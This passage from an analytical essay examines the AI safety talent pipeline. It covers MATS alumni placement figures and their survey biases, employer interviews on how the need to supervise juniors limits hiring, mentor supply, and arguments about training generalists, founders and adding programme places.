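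About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. The compiler used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in the field, and calls this figure directional. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but not explicitly on a safety team.

### What the MATS figure of 80% covers

MATS gives the same share for its own alumni but defines working in the field broadly. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. Kidd considers that a fine outcome, and it may be, but a one-year grant isn't a permanent job and doesn't show that an employer had room to hire them.

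When MATS advertised its winter 2026 cohort, it applied the 80% figure only to the roughly 300 alumni who had finished before 2025. Kidd's version includes nearly 150 more, many of whom were still on an extension or had only just started looking for work.

An earlier survey shows how much the definition matters. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, including 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research.

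People who have done well are also more likely to answer a survey from the programme that helped them. The true share of alumni in the field was between 36%, if none of those who didn't answer the 2024 survey were in it, and 90%, if all of them were. It was presumably closer to 90%, but the survey alone can't establish that. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and was starting to doubt that getting one would make much difference.

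MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies from roughly 450 people, an even lower response rate. For most cohorts, 90% or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations. But 33 of the 106 people whom MATS could match to a cohort came from the summer 2025 programme or its extension, and were still at MATS or had barely left. The results also put between 50% and 100% of each cohort at frontier AI companies, which can't be right if, as Kidd says, about 22% of all alumni work on safety at for-profit companies. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound.

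Even a complete record of alumni careers would not show how many alumni would have had the same careers without the programmes. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and email potential mentors in the hope of a reply. This comparison is sensible, but nobody has published figures on how such researchers do.

MATS could roughly estimate how much it raises fellows' chances of working in the field by following up people it nearly accepted, such as those on its waiting list for summer 2026. If 80% of fellows and 60% of the people who never got off the waiting list were in the field two years later, the programme would have added at most about 20 percentage points. Some of that gap would come from selection, because mentors judged the people on the list slightly weaker.

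### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. The work suffers when a senior researcher supervises too many newcomers, which can happen when an organisation hires too fast. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, even when they can afford to hire more people.

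This makes a hiring mistake serious, so employers rely on people they trust. They give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a known safety researcher, than to a degree, an interview or even a publication. An ordinary academic reference counts for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS alumni report gaining credentials and contacts as well as skills. In the 2025 survey, 32 cited better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

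AI tools have raised the standard further. Interviewees found that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents because they can spot and correct an agent's poor designs. Juniors more often accept what the agent writes, and someone then has to rewrite it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to do technical work and more people who can choose good problems and direct AI systems.

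AI agents can increasingly run the experiments that a mentor suggests, and they don't need career mentoring. That is bad news for the typical fellow, who learns research by running such experiments. For now, employers mostly want what MATS calls iterators, people who quickly test ideas within an established line of research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers, who manage researchers and projects, because few candidates have experience of both research and management.

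The interviews also revealed limits unrelated to supervision. Some large organisations had people free to supervise newcomers but couldn't get approval for more posts. AI companies often fill jobs building safety methods into products with their own engineers, since outsiders don't know the systems. In governance, candidates with good technical knowledge often didn't understand how a government department or legislature works.

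MATS chose the organisations, and its write-up summarises impressions from interviews, few of them on governance. MATS also has an interest in the result, since employers who need long observation and trusted references need a programme like MATS. But the central finding fits evidence from an employer with no programme to promote. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider in 2026 that a shortage of people rather than money limited its growth, according to a summary in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and wanted to be many times larger, but it had 35 staff, only four more than a year earlier.

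METR's trouble hiring is compatible with a surplus of fellows, because a salary of half a million dollars is for someone who can lead work from the first week, and few people leaving a 12-week programme can. Kidd describes managers at AI companies who have 10 to 20 people reporting to them. A manager with that many reports would struggle to give a new hire an hour of help a day, but a hire who could soon manage others would let the team take on more people.

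### Whether mentors are scarce

Mentor numbers may seem to contradict the view that supervision is the main limit. For summer 2025, MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors and ran the cohort with 57. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of applicants. That cohort had at least 50 mentors, so at least about 185 people must have applied, some 60% more than half a year earlier. This increase is closer to Kidd's earlier growth rate for mentor applications than to the lower rate from January.

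MATS could have run much larger cohorts if it had accepted every willing mentor. At the summer 2025 ratio of 1.7 fellows per mentor, the 58 prospective mentors it turned away could have taken about 99 more fellows, doubling the cohort. The roughly 135 it turned away for winter could have taken about 230.

But willing mentors may not be good ones, and MATS rejects most of those its selection committee rates poorly. In the 2024 alumni survey, the mentors who provided the least value tended to have little time or little mentoring experience, so accepting every willing mentor would probably have made the programme worse. One critic of MATS's selections complained in the comments on Kidd's essay that it had dropped mentors working on the hardest problems in favour of others working on easier, less useful ones. Kidd said that the complaint referred to two people and that the decision had been difficult.

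Mentoring a fellow is also much less work than employing one. A MATS mentor must give each fellow at least an hour a week for 12 weeks, MATS supplies a research manager, and nobody has to fund a salary afterwards. A researcher might be willing to do that twice a year and still have no room for a junior on their own team. The surplus of mentor applicants shows that supervision doesn't limit the number of fellowship places at MATS, at least at moderate quality, but it is weak evidence of how many juniors employers could take on.

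At roughly SPAR's ratio of 2.5 fellows per mentor, 2,000 fellows across the field would need 800 mentors, more than the 604 technical FTEs in the head count. Some mentors work in policy, and some serve in several programmes. Many others must be academics, doctoral students or people with other jobs, which is another sign that the head count is too low.

### The case for training generalists

Kairos and Constellation think the tightest shortage is of generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage projects, make grants, recruit staff or start organisations. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five suitable people. They expect funding to grow over the next few years and worry that nobody will be there to spend it well. They also see diminishing returns from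 additional researchers, particularly outside the top 10%.

This is hard to reconcile with MATS's interviews, in which employers struggled to find researchers. The most likely explanation is that "qualified" means different things. Dozens of applicants may have the skills for a research job, but only one or two may be able to do it without much help. In that case, researchers and generalists are both scarce because few people can take responsibility for a piece of work.

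By Kairos and Constellation's figures, there are about seven research fellows for every fellow training for another kind of role. But they also put the workforce at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists, or perhaps ten to one, so training is no more weighted towards research than the existing jobs are. Their case therefore depends on showing that the field has the wrong mix of jobs, or that the 300 or so non-research fellows are training for too many different roles. They make the second argument, and estimate that fellowships produce only five to ten new hires a year who can build up the field itself.

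Kairos and Constellation made this argument while announcing the Generator Residency, their own programme for generalists, so they are not neutral. They acknowledge that larger non-profits can hire experienced accountants or lawyers from outside the field. But they think programme managers and grantmakers need to understand the field well, because people who don't will overlook promising projects.

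An experienced hiring manager, replying to a similar argument, said they could turn a technical person into an adequate people manager, and had done so, but couldn't teach a professional manager enough to set priorities for technical work. If that's generally true, research fellowships may be a reasonable place to find future managers. But Kairos and Constellation say that research fellows rarely move into other roles, though their evidence is anecdotal.

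Founders could add more to employment than anyone else, because new organisations create jobs. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, and MATS counts more than 30 of these. The technical organisations in the head count have nine FTEs on average. Thirty of that size would employ 270 people, about as many as a field of 1,100 adds in a year at 25% growth. The average overstates how many people a new venture is likely to employ, because it excludes those that closed.

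Neel Nanda, commenting on Kidd's essay, was glad to see more good founders but didn't want to encourage junior people to start organisations. A founder has to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to, and Nanda thought most attempts to start an interpretability organisation would fail. Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and that field-building and advocacy groups don't need a leader with research skills. The two largely agree about research organisations, which Kidd also thinks strong researchers should start. Founding these would take some of the senior people whom existing employers want as supervisors, at least until the new organisations have trained their own.

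*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that two new programmes had come out of the Generator Residency by November 2026. One is M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other prepares technical people for policy work in Washington. Generalists can evidently start programmes quickly, but both of these add to the number of trained people looking for work. M3 is more likely to ease the shortage of supervisors, because its fellows are already senior.

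### Whether more places would help

Some organisers and funders think that the field simply needs more programme places. Kidd wants AI safety to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years and names training programmes and founders as the main constraints. Growing tenfold in that time takes 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold takes 78%. Growth of 25% a year would make the field six times as large, so a moderate speed-up would reach the lower target. At 78% a year, every four people already in the field would have to train more than three newcomers each year.

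*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite acceptance rates often below 3%. Adding places at these programmes would not increase admissions unless they also lowered their standards. The report doesn't give the number of unfilled places, so the shortfall may be small at most programmes.

Oliver Habryka disputes that the field needs founders or new programmes to grow. Habryka thinks large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can absorb a great deal of talent, and that anyone who only wants a bigger field could help them recruit. But Habryka also thinks the results would often be bad, and that rapid growth worsens the problem of applicants gaming the selection process. Kidd replies that programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, and that even a lower average standard would be worthwhile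 if the total amount of good research increased.

Another commenter had helped run recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020. Their clearest effect on any participant was to make someone with no interest in AI safety want to work on it. A few months later, that person left their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but took the case as a warning about how little control recruiters have over what participants do next.

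More places would help most if employers learned something about the participants. Some of MATS's interviewees wanted longer programmes because they thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let programmes assess four or five times as many people but would remove most of the research. Such trials could help employers find people who are ready now but have no well-known mentor to vouch for them, though they wouldn't turn many newcomers into researchers.
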